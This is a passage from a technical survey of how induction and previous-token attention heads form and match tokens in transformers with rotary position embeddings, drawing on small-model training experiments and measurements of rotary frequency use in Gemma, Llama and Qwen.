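(Rⁱ W_Q xᵢ) · (Rʲ W_K W_OV xⱼ₋₁) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R^(−Δ) W_K W_OV xⱼ₋₁

This leaves out the rescaling that models apply to the stream before each layer. In the running example, i is 60 and j is 11, so the head compares "Mr" at position 60 with the copy of "Mr" from position 10 that is stored at position 11. The rotation between them is 49 steps because it depends on the position of the copy, not the position of the original token.

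The matrices in the middle form the link between the two heads:

C(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R^(−Δ) W_K W_OV

GPT-2 has no rotation, so a single matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K W_OV, describes K-composition for every pair of positions. In a rotary model, there is a different matrix for each offset. A head that matches "Mr" with "Mr" 49 tokens back may therefore fail to do so 5,000 tokens back.

The matrices in the family are closely related. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes a rotary score as a sum of cosine and sine terms in the offset, and the same expansion works here:

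C(Δ) = Σₘ [cos(gₘΔ) Sₘ + sin(gₘΔ) Tₘ]

Sₘ is the part of W_Qᵀ W_K W_OV that passes through rotary pair m, and Tₘ is the same product with the key part rotated by 90 degrees. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, so the link at every offset is a weighted sum of the same 128 matrices, two per pair, and only the weights change with the offset.

At Δ = 0 the sine terms vanish and every cosine is 1, leaving the GPT-2 formula. A measurement that multiplies the weights together and ignores the rotation, like the K-composition scores Li computed for Pythia-410m, therefore describes the link at offset 0. Induction uses that offset only when a token immediately repeats, because the token after the earlier copy is then the current token. At short offsets, the static matrix is still a good approximation for the slow pairs, which have hardly turned, but it may be badly wrong for the fast pairs.

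The eigenvalue test from the 2021 paper, which takes positive eigenvalues as a sign of matching, has the same limitation. If a rotary pair matches perfectly at offset 0, its eigenvalues at offset Δ have real parts proportional to cos(gₘΔ), which turn negative once the pair has rotated more than a quarter turn. Elhage and colleagues avoided this complication in their own models because, as they note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, their position scheme does not distort the QK matrices as rotary attention does.

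### What distance costs a perfect match

Suppose the query for "Mr" and the mark for "preceded by Mr" point in exactly the same direction in pair m before rotation. At offset Δ, the pair then contributes cos(gₘΔ) of its full strength:

| Frequency gₘ (radians per token) | Δ = 5 | Δ = 49 | Δ = 1,000 | Δ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.86 | −0.88 |
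| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.88 | −0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.88 |

At an offset of 1,000, a pair with a frequency of 0.0001 has turned 0.1 radians and keeps 99.5% of the match. A pair with a frequency of 0.01 has turned 10 radians, or about one and a half turns, and contributes −0.84, so an exact match lowers the score. The same pair contributes 0.96 at offset 5,000 only because its rotation there happens to be close to a whole number of turns. At offset 5,300, it contributes −0.92.

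Training could also set a starting angle between the query and key pieces, which changes the distance at which they match best. A pair with a frequency of 0.001 radians per token and a starting angle of −1 radian matches best 1,000 tokens back, but has only 54% of its full strength for very close matches. Only a pair that barely rotates over the whole text can match equally well at every distance.

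The model trained by Fittschen and colleagues fits this account. In its four induction heads, the 12 slowest of the 32 rotary pairs carry 84–88% of the squared length of the queries and keys, and the eight fastest carry 2–3%. Fittschen and colleagues also built heads by hand, which match tokens using only those 12 slowest pairs and give matching tokens an average score of 12.

Even these pairs lose much of the match within that model's context of 2,048 tokens. Their frequencies run from 0.0032 down to 0.00013. Suppose each contributes 1 to the score of a perfect match at offset 0, and 2,000 other tokens score zero. Adding the cosines and applying the softmax gives:

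| Offset of the match | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 11.97 | 99% |
| 500 | 9.50 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 5.24 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 3.57 | 2% |

The score falls by a little over half between offsets 0 and 1,000, but because the softmax is exponential, the match loses nearly all its attention. A head could compensate by making the match stronger, which raises the score at every offset. It could also rely more on the very slowest pairs, but this leaves fewer dimensions for telling apart the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary. Using one pair instead of twelve, for example, reduces the number of dimensions from 24 to two.

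*Full Attention Strikes Back* makes the same argument about heads that retrieve text from far back. Their fast pairs become sensitive to distance at long range, while their slow pairs better preserve the signal that identifies the right token. The paper uses this to select tokens with little computation, scoring them on the slow, low-frequency pairs alone.

### Partial rotation and very long texts

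Partial rotation offers a way around the trade-off. *AdaRoPE* (2026) treats it as ordinary RoPE with some of the frequencies set to zero, so that setting all of them to zero gives NoPE. A pair with zero frequency has a cosine of 1 at every offset and never loses a match. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly splits the score into a sum over rotary pairs, which depends on distance, and a sum over the other dimensions, which does not. The link between the heads splits in the same way:

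C(Δ) = C₀ + (a sum over the rotary pairs)

C₀ is one fixed matrix, as in GPT-2. An induction head in Pythia-410m could do all its matching through C₀ and find "Mr" equally well 5 or 5,000 tokens back. The rotary pairs could still add a preference for certain distances. Llama-3-8B rotates every dimension, so its heads have no C₀ and can only approximate one with their slowest-rotating pairs.

Barbero and colleagues proved that this approximation must eventually fail for a head with a single rotary pair. A token can receive more than half of a head's attention only if no other token outscores it. In such a head, the sign of a token's score depends on its offset. RoPE's frequencies never divide a full turn evenly, so in a long enough text the rotation comes arbitrarily close to every angle. The target token can therefore be moved to where its score is negative and another token to where its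 score is positive, which makes the head attend to the wrong one. They conclude that RoPE has no robust channels for content, and they propose p-RoPE, which stops rotating the slowest pairs.

In practice, the length at which a head fails depends heavily on the base, and the theorem does not give it. For a head of width 128 with base 10,000, the slowest pair reaches a quarter turn, where a perfect match contributes nothing, after about 13,600 tokens. With base 500,000, this takes about 640,000 tokens. Over the 128,000-token context of Llama 3.1, the slowest pair would make more than two full turns at the smaller base. At the larger base it turns only 18 degrees, so a perfect match still contributes 95% of its full value. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why a larger base helps with long contexts. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to induction in current models at their intended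 lengths, if their heads match on the slowest pairs.

### The variant that passes a position

Another way to build an induction head does pass a position between heads. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of it in GPT-2 and called it a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. The earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token instead of to the previous position. The table compares the two circuits on the running example in a model with absolute embeddings, following the steps that Li and colleagues give:

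| Step | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head works at | 11, "Dursley" | 60, the second "Mr" |
| It attends to | 10, the previous position | 10, which holds the same token |
| It writes | The identity of "Mr" | The position embedding of 10 |
| Induction head's query at 60 | "Mr" | "Position 10", moved forward by one |
| What the query matches at 11 | The mark "preceded by Mr" | The position embedding of 11 |

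Both circuits end with the induction head at position 60 attending to "Dursley". If the position embeddings are sinusoidal, the induction head's weights can include a rotation that shifts a position forward by one.

This circuit fails in two places under RoPE. The earlier head can attend to the first "Mr", but it cannot copy a position embedding from there, because the residual stream does not contain one and the values are not rotated. Even if the induction head received the number 10, there would be no position embedding at position 11 to match with it. Rotation affects the attention score only through the offset between query and key. To use that offset, the query at position 60 would need to encode "49 back", but the earlier head's output does not record how far back it attended.

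*Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough, explains that when a model adds position embeddings only to the inputs of queries and keys, attention can depend on position, but no head can move position information from one token to another. It adds that the variant might still be possible if a model worked out positions for itself and wrote them into the residual stream, though its author knew of no evidence that this happens.

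### Position that the stream still holds

A rotary model's residual stream starts without position information but gains some, partly through the causal mask. Suppose a head at position n attends equally to the n tokens available to it, and their values are unrelated vectors of equal length. The average of these vectors is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n, so the head's output at position 50 is about a fifth as long as its output at position 2. Later layers can use this length as a rough measure of position.

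*'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes this effect in a two-layer model without MLPs. When a token had appeared twice before with different successors, the model gave the more recent successor a higher probability if that successor was within a few tokens of the end. The induction head also attended more to recent positions on random tokens. This trend remained after the author removed the position embeddings, even in a test with only one first-layer head active. The author tentatively attributes the trend to first-layer outputs shrinking as the heads average over more tokens. Seven of the eight first-layer heads had outputs that shrank this way. The eighth attended strongly to its own position, so it averaged over fewer tokens and its output shrank less.

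The model in that experiment did not use RoPE, but the explanation should also apply to models that do, since RoPE leaves values unrotated and their heads also compute weighted averages of them. If so, an induction head would attend slightly more to some positions than others, in addition to any effect of rotation.

A different source is the start-of-text token, which always occupies the same position. Its offset from any other token is therefore that token's absolute position, and a rotary head can turn this into a signal in the stream. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) gives a construction that tests whether position i leaves remainder r when divided by m:

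1. One rotary pair turns once every m tokens. It gives the start token a score proportional to cos(2π(i − r)/m), which reaches its maximum only when i has the right remainder.
2. An unrotated pair gives every other token the same fixed score, set just below that maximum.
3. The value vector is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else.

With large enough scores and finite-precision arithmetic, the head writes exactly 1 at positions that leave remainder r when divided by m, and exactly 0 elsewhere. For m = 4 and r = 1, it writes 1 at positions 1, 5, 9 and so on. Several such heads together could specify a position precisely. Standard RoPE can only approximate the construction, because none of its frequencies completes a turn in a whole number of tokens. A fully rotated model also has to replace the unrotated pair with one that rotates very slowly. The construction shows what a rotary head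 can express, but trained models may not do anything similar.

Most of the evidence from trained models comes from models with no position scheme, where probes can predict absolute position from the hidden layers. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* conjectures that the causal mask lets each token estimate how many tokens precede it. A rotary model has the same mask, so it should have access to the same information. But this information is less useful for a rotary model to learn or keep, because its heads can get relative position from the rotation.

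A successful probe also does not show that the model has a usable address for each token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested this by training models on sequences in which position mattered either near the beginning or near the end. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the models learned a bias towards the beginning but not towards the end. If the mask worked as a full position encoding, they should have learned either bias. The paper concludes that the mask creates a bias towards early tokens, which helps only when the task favours them.

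Recovering a token's exact position seems to require either a recognisable start token or a change to the mask. If every token carries the same number, an ordinary softmax average returns that number, however many tokens there are. *StableMask* (2024) changes the mask so that the result can vary with the number of tokens, and proves that a single first-layer head can then recover absolute position using two dimensions of the residual stream. It compares this with a construction for ordinary masks that relies on a start token and needs three dimensions.

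GPT-2 small has position embeddings but appears to depend on the mask as well. In an informal analysis, averaging the position embeddings over each group of ten neighbouring tokens left its sharpest previous-token head almost unchanged, but preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupted the head. Earlier layers therefore seem to supply information about the order of nearby tokens that the averaged embeddings lacked. A rotary previous-token head does not require this information from earlier layers, because rotation separates neighbouring tokens directly.

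To use the pointer variant, a rotary model would need a layer that writes positions accurate to a single token. A later head would have to copy the position of the earlier "Mr", and the induction head would have to add one to it and match the result with the position stored at "Dursley". The start-token construction suggests that a layer could write such positions in principle, but at large offsets the length of an even average changes far too little between neighboring positions to tell them apart. It changes by about 0.05% between positions 1,000 and 1,001. K-composition avoids these steps because it needs only the identity of the previous token, which a rotary head can copy from the stream.

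## Small models trained from scratch with rotary and absolute positions

Researchers can compare position schemes directly by training small models from scratch and changing only the scheme. In two such comparisons, rotary models learned to do induction, but they needed more training steps or more varied data than models with absolute positions.

### Learning a new rule in every sequence

Li trained two-layer transformers without MLPs, with a 128-dimensional residual stream and four heads of width 32 in each layer. Each training sequence follows its own random rule that assigns each token one successor. The next token follows the rule with probability 0.9 and is random otherwise. To predict well, the model has to find an earlier copy of the current token and use the token that followed it, because memorised rules don't apply to new sequences and copying from a fixed distance doesn't work.

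Li trained each type of model from five random seeds. The models with absolute positions all formed the circuit at step 600. Every rotary model took longer, with an average of 940 steps and a standard deviation of 55. Both types then reached the lowest loss that the random tokens allow, so rotation slowed training without reducing final ability.

Rotation still helps compared with having no position scheme (NoPE). *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that RoPE models outperform NoPE models throughout training. At initialisation, a small change in the weights can shift a head's attention towards the previous token much more in a RoPE model than in a NoPE model, and this gap widens in deeper layers.

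### Penalising the usual solution

Li also trained models with penalties that discourage particular ways of building the circuit. The first penalty acts on M = W_Qᵀ W_K, the matrix that gives a head's score before any rotation. If M is symmetric, swapping the query and key tokens leaves this score unchanged. The penalty is the share of M's squared size that comes from its antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, so it pushes M towards symmetry.

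The second penalty applies only to rotary models. A rotary pair with height Aₘ and starting angle φₘ contributes

Aₘ cos(gₘΔ + φₘ) = Aₘ cos φₘ cos(gₘΔ) − Aₘ sin φₘ sin(gₘΔ).

The cosine term is the same for a token Δ positions back and a token Δ positions ahead, so only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. Li calls this part of the score the rotary phase, and the second penalty pushes it to zero.

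Both penalties removed almost everything they targeted, yet every model still learned the task:

| Position scheme | Penalty on | Average steps to form the circuit | Relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing | 600 | 1 |
| Absolute | Asymmetry of M | 1,740 | 2.9 |
| Rotary | Nothing | 940 | 1 |
| Rotary | Asymmetry of M | about 1,560 | 1.66 |
| Rotary | Rotary phase | about 1,300 | 1.4 |

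Li registered four predictions before the experiment. The first, that unpenalised absolute models would be fastest, held, but the other three failed at least in part. Suppressing the phase delayed rotary models far less than predicted. Symmetry slowed absolute models more than expected, and it slowed rotary models too.

Absolute models had the largest slowdown in the experiment. An absolute head can learn that a query from position 60 should match the vector for position 59. If M is symmetric, a query from position 59 must match position 60 equally well. The head can still work, because the causal mask hides position 60 from position 59, but it needs a matrix that scores both neighbours above the current position. Training took almost three times as long to find such a matrix. Li reports in a companion note that encouraging the symmetric solution instead of penalising the alternative reduced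 this factor to 1.3.

Symmetry in M restricts a rotary head less, because the rotation can distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. Suppose all tokens share a direction v, and the head reads only this direction, producing the same query q and the same key k for every token. Then M = (q·k) v vᵀ, which is symmetric whatever q and k are, but the key can still be rotated ahead of the query by one token's rotation. Li's trained heads are consistent with this, so this part of the fourth prediction held. With M almost perfectly symmetric, they kept a full share of rotary phase, and their scores varied with the offset just as in unpenalised models.

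Suppressing the phase rules out that solution, since the key can no longer lead the query by one token's rotation. Each φₘ has to be zero or half a turn, so a pair can only add or subtract a plain cosine. If every pair adds one, the score peaks at offset 0, but subtracting some of them can move the peak. In a head of width 32 with base 10,000, the two fastest frequencies are 1 and about 0.56. Subtracting the first cosine with height 2 and adding the second with height 5 gives these scores:

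| Offset Δ | −2 cos(Δ) | 5 cos(0.56Δ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.08 | 4.23 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 2.16 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 1.98 | −0.58 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.31 | −3.14 | −1.83 |

Between offsets 0 and 1, the subtracted wave falls by 0.92 and the added wave by only 0.77, so the total rises, giving the previous token a small lead of about 0.15. With freely chosen phases, pairs of the same heights would give it a lead of 1.69. The total is also higher at offsets 9 and 10 than at offset 1, so a real head would need more pairs to lower the total there.

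Li's phase-free heads learned a cosine-only pattern that peaks at the previous token. Training therefore finds the solution that uses the phase fastest in these rotary models, but the circuit can form without it. Removing the phase from a trained model could still be harmful, because that model has not been trained to use a substitute.

### One head with a chosen frequency

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, controlled which frequencies a head could use by training models with one layer, one head and a single rotary pair whose frequency they set. Each prompt had 32 tokens and a final query. They trained separate models at ten frequencies, from zero (equivalent to NoPE) to 0.19 radians per token (one full turn over the prompt).

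Two of their tasks require opposite abilities:

- **Index task.** The query gives a position, such as 12, and the model has to return the symbol at that position.
- **Retrieval task.** Each earlier token combines a symbol with a number, such as "A4". The query is a symbol, and the model has to return the number that goes with it.

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head whose scores depend only on content cannot solve the index task, and that a simple head whose scores depend only on position cannot solve the retrieval task. In training, the index task needed the higher frequencies and the retrieval task needed the lower ones.

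A head can solve the index task by giving every token the same key and rotating the query by an angle that depends on the requested position. The trained heads learned this solution. Their keys converged on a single direction, much like the constant keys of a rotary previous-token head, and their query angles encoded the requested positions. Low frequencies fail because they barely separate neighbouring positions. The correct position outscores its neighbours by 1.8% of the maximum score at the highest frequency in the experiment, but by less than a millionth of the maximum at the lowest nonzero frequency.

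Accuracy also depended on the answer's position in the prompt. Index models with too low a frequency did worst when the answer was in the middle, where it has close competitors on both sides. Retrieval models with too high a frequency did best in the middle. A single rotary pair can align a query with matching keys at only one distance, and aligning them at the middle limits the misalignment at both ends.

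A third task, which Urrutia and colleagues call partial induction, is closer to what an induction head does. The query symbol appears at least twice in the prompt with different numbers, and the model must return the most recent pairing. Each symbol is in the same token as its number, so the task needs no previous-token head. It tests only content matching, which is the second half of the induction circuit, and a preference for recent matches.

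A head with one rotary pair could not solve this task, but a head with two could if one pair did not rotate and the other rotated slowly enough. In the construction for 16 symbols, the unrotated pair gives a matching symbol a score of 1 and any other symbol at most 0.92. The slow pair adds cos(gΔ), which is larger for more recent tokens, so the more recent of two matches scores higher. If g is below about 0.012 radians per token, this cosine stays above 0.92 throughout the prompt, and even the oldest match scores higher than the newest mismatch.

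The result supports the division of labour described earlier, in which an induction head matches content on slow or unrotated pairs. But "high frequency" has a limited meaning in these experiments. In a head of width 128 with base 10,000, the 12 fastest pairs rotate faster than 0.19 radians per token. A real head can use these pairs by combining several of them.

### Labelled items and varied data

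In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) found that RoPE has a disadvantage beyond slower training. Their two-layer models have the main components of Llama, including MLPs and the same kind of normalisation. Each prompt contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then a ninth item whose label the model has to predict. An item is a vector of 64 numbers, a noisy copy of its class's random prototype vector. The 8,192 classes share 32 labels.

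The model can solve the task by induction, identifying each label by the item before it. But it can also memorise during training which label belongs to which class. To separate the two abilities, Huang and colleagues test the model on new classes and on familiar classes with their labels swapped. In-context accuracy is the average of the two results.

Replacing absolute positions with RoPE markedly lowered in-context accuracy across a range of training data. The previous-token heads became weaker, and the attention of the induction heads became more diffuse. An appendix compares four position schemes while varying the number of item–label pairs and the complexity of the data, which grows with the number of classes and with how often a class repeats within a prompt:

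- ALiBi models performed about as well as RoPE models.
- Hybrid models, which combine absolute positions with RoPE, fell between the RoPE models and the absolute ones.
- All four schemes did worse as the number of pairs grew.
- More complex data narrowed the gap considerably. With eight pairs, all four schemes could reach near-perfect accuracy.

With RoPE, the models therefore needed more varied training data to learn induction, but they could still learn it. Low in-context accuracy can also mean that a model memorised the classes instead, since memorising also lowers the training loss. Having more classes makes memorising harder and induction more useful.

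Huang and colleagues suggest that RoPE lacks the discrete offset cues of absolute positions, which would make copying from the previous token harder to learn. This explanation is incomplete at best, because RoPE puts the offset into every attention score, whereas a head with absolute positions has to learn which positions are neighbours. The short prompts may make the neighbours easy to learn, since 17 positions contain only 16 neighbouring pairs. Wang and Sato found that models with absolute positions had difficulty learning links at late positions, a problem that such short prompts largely avoid.

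Across runs with different training data, in-context accuracy correlated with two measures of the circuit: previous-token attention in the first layer (0.72) and second-layer attention to the correct labels (0.61). Together, the two predicted 91% of the variation in accuracy. The previous-token measure is crude, though, because it averages over all tokens, including items, while the task only requires labels to attend to the token before them.

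The other evidence comes from removing heads in a version of the task with two types of data, in which each label follows a pair of items, one of each type. Huang and colleagues first trained the model on one type and then added the other. They found the head with the strongest previous-token attention and the head with the strongest induction attention, and set the attention of each to zero in turn:

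| Head removed | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.970 |
| Previous-token head | 0.199 |
| Induction head | 0.062 |

The last figure is about chance level for the 16 labels in this version. The model clearly depends on both heads, which correlations alone could not establish. Huang and colleagues do not say which position scheme they used in this test, but their standard architecture includes RoPE.

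### Whether the items lack a shared direction

The synthetic items may put RoPE at a disadvantage that ordinary text does not. A rotary previous-token head needs keys with a component that is the same for every token. In the models Cheng and colleagues studied, this component comes from token embeddings that lie on a cone or from large bias vectors. Huang and colleagues draw their prototypes from a distribution in which every vector is as likely as its opposite. The first layer computes its keys linearly from these items, and its normalisation only rescales them, so no key matrix can give all items a common component unless the model has a bias term. If one item's key gives a score of 2 at some offset, an equally likely item gives −2 at the same offset.

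A query matrix can map all 32 labels to the same vector because the space has 64 dimensions. The keys are harder, because the head must attend from a label to the item before it, which requires a reliable key whatever that item is. Absolute positions solve this problem by adding a known vector at each position, which the head can match regardless of the item.

This explanation is an inference, and none of the experiments tests it directly. The designs differ in several ways besides their inputs:

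| | Li | Urrutia and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two layers, no MLPs | One layer, one head | Two layers with MLPs |
| Inputs | Discrete tokens | Discrete tokens | Random vectors centred on zero |
| Can all keys share a direction? | Yes | Yes | Not in the first layer, without a bias |
| Needs a previous-token head? | Yes | No | Yes, in the standard circuit |
| Result with RoPE | Circuit forms after a delay | Depends on the frequency | Needs more complex data |

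The training theorem from Cheng and colleagues is consistent with the inference, because every embedding in their model contains the same extra vector. The theorem does not cover models without that vector.

Some of Huang and colleagues' results fit the shared-direction explanation less well. Their hybrid models have position vectors that could supply a shared direction, yet they did worse than models with only absolute positions. RoPE models also reached near-perfect accuracy on complex data, although those items had no shared direction either.

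One possible reason is that a sharp previous-token head is not necessary. A first-layer head that attends equally to every position up to its own would write an item at position 5 into its label at position 6 with weight 1/6, and into the next label, at position 8, with weight 1/8. A second-layer head could use this difference to find the right label, although the margin would be much smaller than with a previous-token head. This explanation would fit the diffuse attention in the rotary models, but it is also untested.

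The ALiBi result is inconclusive because ALiBi models could have weak previous-token heads for a different reason from RoPE models. ALiBi's distance penalty does not depend on keys, so items centred on zero cannot cancel it, but it always favours the current token over the previous one. If content has no effect on the scores, the previous token gets at most about a quarter of the attention late in a prompt, whatever the slope.

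A direct test would add the same fixed vector to every item, or a trained bias to every key, and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged. If the missing direction explains RoPE's disadvantage, most of the gap should disappear.

### Applying the results to larger models

Training small models can isolate the effect of one design choice because everything else can be held fixed. Li's penalties, for example, show that two-layer models can form the circuit without using the solution they usually learn. Observing a released model could not establish this because it shows only the solution that one training run reached.

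The solution that a small model learns first may not be the one that a larger model has after much longer training. Li's small models with absolute positions tended to learn an antisymmetric M, and took almost three times as long to learn a symmetric one. But the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B have more nearly symmetric profiles.

The delays do not transfer directly to language models either. The difference between 600 and 940 steps comes from a task on which induction is the only useful strategy. A language model learns many other things at the same time, and Li observed Pythia's circuit forming within the first few billion tokens of training. The 340-step difference on the synthetic task cannot be converted into a delay at that scale.

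Model size also complicates the comparison. With data complexity held fixed, adding layers or heads made Huang and colleagues' single-type models rely more on memorising and less on context. Large language models need not be poor at induction as a result, because natural text is far more varied than the synthetic data. The small Llama-architecture model that Fittschen and colleagues trained on English had strong previous-token and induction heads. Huang and colleagues also found such heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a released rotary model, though they describe the link from their small models to large ones as qualitative.

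These short prompts barely test the hardest part of rotary induction, which is matching content over long distances. A standard prompt has 17 positions in Huang and colleagues' experiments and 33 in Urrutia and colleagues'. Over 33 tokens, a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.01 radians per token turns less than a third of a radian, so it can match content almost as if it did not rotate. Success on these tasks is therefore little evidence that an induction head can match "Mr" with a mark thousands of tokens back.

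## Attention patterns and rotary frequency use in released models

Training has already determined which rotary frequencies each head in a released model uses, so researchers start by examining the trained heads. Some measure the size of each rotary pair in the queries and keys. Others look for heads with a positional attention pattern and then work out how those heads produce it.

### What the size of a rotary pair measures

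Barbero and colleagues measure how much a head uses rotary pair m by the average lengths of its query and key components in that pair, ‖qₘ‖ and ‖kₘ‖. The pair contributes ‖qₘ‖‖kₘ‖ times a cosine to the attention score, so a pair with short components has little effect.

Long pieces do not guarantee a large effect. Two pieces at right angles contribute nothing to the score, and a contribution that is the same for every key has no effect because the softmax cancels it. Suppose a slow pair adds −35 to the score of every nearby token, while a fast pair adds 2 to the score of the previous token alone. The slow pair ranks far higher by length, but only the fast pair changes the attention pattern, multiplying the previous token's weight relative to the others by e², or about 7.4.

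*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) proposes measuring frequency use by averaging a² + b² over many inputs and positions, where a·cos(gₘΔ) + b·sin(gₘΔ) is each dimension pair's contribution to the attention score. But a² + b² always equals ‖qₘ‖²‖kₘ‖², the square of the same upper bound. The measure improves on averaging query and key lengths separately because it multiplies the lengths for actual pairs of tokens, but it has the same limitations.

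Applied to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the measure shows that the model's reliance on low frequencies is learned. Before training, the model uses all frequencies almost evenly. After training, low frequencies dominate, and the profile is much the same on general instructions as on school mathematics problems. The pattern is therefore stored in the weights rather than determined by each text.

### Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B

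Gemma 7B has 16 heads per layer, each 256 dimensions wide, which gives 128 rotary pairs per head. Barbero and colleagues averaged each pair's length over ten Shakespeare quotations and found that the slowest pairs were the longest in every layer. The model also made some use of the fast pairs, mainly in the first and last layers. Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic gave very similar profiles. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause.

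Two heads in the first layer differ from this average because their keys have large norms on the fastest pairs. In head 5, each token attends to itself, and in head 8, each token attends to the previous one. A head in the last layer where each token attends to itself also relies mostly on the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues could consistently identify positional heads by their use of high frequencies.

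They could not explain why Gemma has heads in which each token attends to itself, since the residual stream already carries each token's content forward. In Fittschen and colleagues' small model, such heads amplify each token's identity for the previous-token heads to pass on, which suggests one use for them.

To see how closely head 8 follows the constant-query construction, Barbero and colleagues compared its scores with the highest possible score, which a query and key reach when they line up perfectly after rotation:

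| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 76.5 | 79.1 | 102.4 | 61.3 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Score for the previous token | 31.0 | 35.3 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
| Score for the current token | 3.3 | 5.2 | −1.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The previous token's score reaches only 18–45% of the maximum, whereas the construction would reach 100%. For head 5, the current token reaches 70–81% on tokens 2 to 7. Barbero and colleagues attribute the previous token's larger gap to the difficulty of learning a separate rotation for every pair. Slow pairs that subtract from every score, like those in Fittschen and colleagues' model, would also widen the gap, because they lengthen the queries and keys without raising the score. The shortfall hardly affects the choice between the two tokens, because even the smallest lead in the table,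 10.6, gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one.

Another Gemma head combines fast and slow pairs. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as at the "m" of "I'm", and otherwise to the start-of-text token. The fastest pairs are active, which a head would need to pick out the previous position. A single slow pair, number 119, makes the head attend to the start token by default. For ordinary tokens, this pair's query piece is always close to (−4.1, 11.3) and its key piece is close to (11.2, −3.5). Their dot product is about −85.5, or −5.3 after division by the square root of the head's width. With the start token's key piece, the result is +1.6.

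Pair 119 therefore distinguishes the start token from all others, but not "Mr" from "Dursley". Barbero and colleagues describe such slow pairs as channels for semantic information. An induction head needs finer distinctions, because it has to tell thousands of tokens apart.

The same measurement on Llama 3.1 8B also showed longer queries and keys on the slow pairs and no pattern in the values. One head in the last layer used the fast pairs heavily and attended from each token to itself. The check did not include a previous-token head, so the detailed evidence on that pattern comes from Gemma.

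In Gemma, the long pieces begin at a frequency of about 0.0006 radians per token and cover roughly the slowest 20% of pairs. In Llama 3.1, whose RoPE base is 500,000 instead of 10,000, the long pieces cover roughly the slowest 38%. Barbero and colleagues put Llama 3.1's starting frequency at about 0.0001, but their expression for it, 500,000^(−40/64), equals about 0.00027. Either way, they infer that a larger base gives the model more pairs slow enough to be useful.

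*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) repeats the measurement on a 124-million-parameter rotary model trained on web text. In all layers, only a few frequencies again had long pieces, but the profile looked different from Gemma's. The paper suggests that the large differences in model size and training may explain the mismatch.

### Heads that attend at a fixed offset

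Cheng and colleagues started from attention patterns instead. Their average slash score for an offset Δ is the average attention weight from each position to the position Δ tokens earlier. At Δ = 1, this is essentially the previous-token score that Olsson and colleagues used. Cheng and colleagues computed the score on 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and left out the first four positions, which attract unusually large weights. A head counts as slash-dominant at an offset if its score at that offset is at least 0.1.

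By this standard, the lists contain 39 heads at Δ = 1 in Gemma-7B, 50 in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 86 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, spread from the first layers to the last. But a head can meet this standard while giving 90% of its attention to other tokens. If a previous-token head must give more than half its attention to the previous token, Gemma has one, Llama has two and Qwen has at least three.

The table shows some of the strongest heads at Δ = 1. L0H7 means layer 0, head 7, counting both from zero. The last two columns give the share of the queries' or keys' total squared size that lies along a single direction. This share would be 1 if the vectors all pointed the same way.

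| Model | Head | Score on real text | Score on random tokens | Queries | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | L0H7 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | L19H13 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 | L0H2 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 | L14H26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | L21H15 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | L13H13 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | L0H6 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

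Gemma's L0H7 appears to be the head that Barbero and colleagues call head 8, counting from one. L0H4, in which each token puts essentially all its attention on itself, appears to be their head 5.

For the random-token test, Cheng and colleagues drew every token independently from the model's whole vocabulary. The pattern persisted, so it does not depend on meaningful text. It became stronger in most of these heads and doubled in strength in L19H13. A plausible reason is that real text contains more tokens whose content draws some attention away from the previous position. If so, most of these heads are mainly positional but still respond to content.

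### Nearly constant queries and keys

The single-direction shares are high because of how the residual stream and the weights align. Only 17–34% of the squared size of the stream entering these heads lies along one direction, and the weight matrices also span many dimensions. In Gemma's L0H7, it takes 122 dimensions to capture 95% of the query matrix's squared size, but only two to capture 95% of the queries it produces on text.

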